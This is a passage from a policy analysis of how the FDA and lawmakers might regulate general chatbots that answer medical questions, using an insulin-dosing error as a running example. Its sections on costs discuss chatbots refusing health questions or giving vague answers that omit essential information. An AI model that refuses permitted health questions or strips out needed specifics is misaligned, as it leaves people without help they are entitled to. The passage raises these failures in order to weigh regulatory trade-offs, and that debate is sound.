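The FDA suggests that language model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file, which companies building devices on their models could then cite in their own applications. Hall Render says the file could include the sources of training data, known failures, results on medical benchmarks and commitments about updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and a company selling an insulin coach built on the model would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

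The FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Such a file would not directly help a patient who asks a general chatbot about insulin, though it might help someone bring a safer dedicated product to market.

#### What the paper leaves open

The FDA's discussion paper isn't guidance and changes no rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper doesn't help developers decide whether a particular function is a device. The FDA paper also doesn't match the grid to device classes I, II and III, or specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises companies that consider their tools outside the FDA's reach to reconsider. That advice is prudent given where the agency may be heading, but the paper gives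 the FDA no new authority over ChatGPT.

Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. Until then, the agency can set precedents through individual clearances, as it did for change control plans from 2020. It has few such precedents for generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, which conflicts with UpDoc's account of its own clearance.

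### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers, healthcare systems and companies that make foundation models, submitted one with input from the model makers. The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before rating its risk. It also wants objective criteria, with worked examples, for distinguishing information from direction.

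The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that software is riskier just because patients use it. It distinguishes a tool that gathers information for a future appointment from one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't justify treating a chatbot that doses insulin as lower risk. The Chamber would consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and nobody qualified reviews the dose a chatbot gives a patient at dinner.

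The paper also argues against the word "competency", because passing a set of tests doesn't mean software has a doctor's general ability. It favors testing the specific tasks a product is meant to perform. This would be better for patients, since a high average score could hide poor answers about insulin.

Healthcare providers are more concerned with who is held accountable. Their groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal new requirements and wrote that there was no "one-size-fits all approach", according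 to MedTech Dive.

Adopting any of these positions would do little about a product that its maker doesn't present as medical. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, goes further. Its policy director, Luis Gil Abinader, told MedTech Dive before the comments closed that he wanted greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

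### Other ways to close the gap

The FDA could enforce existing law against chatbots' health features. It could send OpenAI a warning letter about Health in ChatGPT, as it did to WHOOP over its blood pressure feature. Martin and Peile urged the agency to act against the earlier ChatGPT Health. Two days after that product was announced, McCarty (2026) observed in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had so far largely escaped the agency's oversight. Enforcement needs no new statute, but OpenAI would dispute the FDA's interpretation of existing law.

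However, people with access to ChatGPT Health mostly asked their health questions outside it. Enforcement could also make some answers worse. If OpenAI responded by removing the medicine list, ChatGPT would be less likely to detect that a man asking about ibuprofen has heart failure.

**Licensing chatbots like clinicians.** Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing framework in *JAMA* in 2026. The FDA cites it in its discussion paper and describes such proposals as combining training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) argued that the FDA's usual process wouldn't work for generative AI because it requires proof for specific clinical purposes. A licence could cover a broad range of medical work, which suits a chatbot better than a separate clearance for every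 question.

But unlike a doctor, a chatbot may run on a different model a month after passing its exam, so examiners would have to retest every substantial update. Otherwise, the licence would cover a version that patients no longer use. Someone would also have to decide what an unlicensed general chatbot may say about medicine, since a complete ban would stop it from explaining even what creatinine is.

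**Duties that depend on actual use.** Lawmakers could require safety testing once a chatbot answers health questions for more than a set number of people, whatever its maker says it is for. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a similar threshold, requiring online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess several kinds of risk, including risks to public health. Gil Abinader's position lends some support to this approach, as does the suggestion from the British workshop that a product's status should depend on its functions and risks.

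This route most directly addresses a gap that comes from relying on stated purpose. OpenAI already publishes figures on health use, so it could hardly claim that counting is impossible. But counting requires a company to classify private conversations, and it measures how many people use a chatbot for health rather than how dangerous the chatbot is. A chatbot with few users would fall below the threshold even if it gave terrible insulin advice. Lawmakers could partly solve this by applying a lower threshold to high-risk requests, such as questions about dosing.

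**Mandatory incident reporting** would require a chatbot's maker to tell a health regulator when it learns that an answer may have contributed to a death or serious injury, as device makers must. The public hearing at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024 included a call to promptly remove consumer health products that prove unsafe, which regulators can't do if nobody tells them about the injuries.

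OpenAI rarely learns what happened after a conversation, so requiring it to report only the injuries it knows about would miss most of them. Requiring OpenAI to search for injuries would uncover more, but the company would have to read or scan people's health conversations. Even a few reports would be better than relying on lawsuits and journal articles, and a reporting requirement wouldn't stop a chatbot from answering anyone.

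**Voluntary standards.** Companies could agree on common tests and publish the results. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group for more than 1,200 technology companies, has written to the FDA about regulating generative AI in healthcare, and its representative promoted consensus standards at the 2024 meeting. Standards are quicker to revise than laws, and a regulator can adopt a good one later. Until a regulator adopts one, companies with poor results can decline to publish them.

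One option is to leave general chatbots alone. Makary defended this when he ran the FDA, arguing mainly that society had accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for the technology. A better argument is that models have improved without device regulation, as OpenAI's comparison with physicians suggests. But even Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to warn about active insulin. If companies have no duty to test, patients depend on each one choosing to find and fix such failures.

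#### One insulin question under each route

Suppose the woman from the earlier dose calculation asks a general chatbot how much insulin to take for her 60 g meal. She forgets to mention the 2 units still active, and the chatbot doesn't ask. It recommends 9 units instead of 7.

| Route | What would probably change for her |
|---|---|
| The FDA's discussion paper | Nothing, unless the dosing function counted as a device. Tests could then expose the missing question before release. |
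| Enforcement against health features | The health feature might refuse or get clearance for dosing. An ordinary chat could still recommend 9 units. |
| Licensing | The chatbot would have to pass tests on insulin or decline to give a dose. |
| Duties based on use | The maker would have to test common dosing questions, and could add a question about recent insulin. |
| Incident reporting | She would still get 9 units. If she had a severe low and the company learned of it, later patients might get a safer answer. |
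| Voluntary standards | She would get a safer answer only if her chatbot's maker adopted a standard that covered active insulin. |
| Leaving chatbots alone | She would get 9 units until the company found the problem and chose to fix it. |

Adding the question about recent insulin would cost a company very little. A rule that made the chatbot refuse altogether would also prevent the 9-unit answer, but she could still make the same mistake doing the arithmetic herself.

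### What regulation could cost

#### Lost access

Some people ask chatbots medical questions because they have no regular provider or can't get an appointment, and in KFF's poll more of them were young than old. These people would lose the most if regulation made chatbots refuse medical questions.

How much people would lose if chatbots broadly refused to give health advice depends on what they did instead. In the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm more often than any model's advice did. That supports keeping chatbots available to people who would otherwise get no advice. The experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that people who can turn to a good website would lose less, although newer models may well help more than the ones it tested. The evidence is good enough to treat lost access as a real drawback of broad refusals, but it doesn't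 show that testing or reporting requirements would reduce access.

#### Blander answers

Existing rules give companies a reason to be vague. For instance, the FDA's wellness policy can protect an app that advises a man with sudden weight gain to see a professional, but not one that tells him why.

Vague answers can be dangerous. Most severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, so a company that removed specific advice to protect itself could increase the most common kind of severe error. Nobody has measured how often regulation has this effect on chatbots. The FDA's plan to count excessive refusal as a failure would help, provided that the tests also penalised cautious answers that left out essential information.

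#### Users moving to open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's involvement, so a regulator couldn't recall every copy. If ChatGPT refused to discuss insulin, some patients might switch to a service built on such a model, which could leave them worse off. Llama, the only open model of the four Draelos and colleagues tested, gave the most problematic answers, though newer open models may do better.

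There is little evidence that patients would switch to open models. Delegates at the British workshop had noticed people turning to general chatbots when a regulated product refused to answer, so some switching is plausible, but this doesn't show that they would choose open models. A hungry person deciding on a dose is more likely to try another free app than to install an open model. Patients would also have little reason to switch if a rule improved answers without increasing refusals.

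#### An advantage for large firms

Large companies can spread the cost of testing over many customers, but Innolitics argues that gathering evidence before sale can bankrupt a small developer. The Chamber warns that a badly designed framework could discourage investment. Leaving the rules unclear also has drawbacks. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, described most generative AI tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while companies wait for clearer rules. In 2024, for example, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need an FDA submission.

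UpDoc was less than three years old when it obtained clearance, about three months after applying and without a new clinical trial. A small firm can therefore get clearance with a narrow product and a close predecessor on the market, but a company with a more novel insulin assistant might need much more evidence. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the discussion paper and argued that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules. He may be right, though a company that already has clearance also benefits when its competitors have to get it.

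Rules for the most popular general chatbots would apply mainly to firms that can afford to comply. Small companies would face a heavier burden if they had to test a product built on a large firm's model without knowing how the model worked or when it would change. Voluntary files would help them only if the large firm chose to submit one, and it has less reason to do so when it sells a competing health product.
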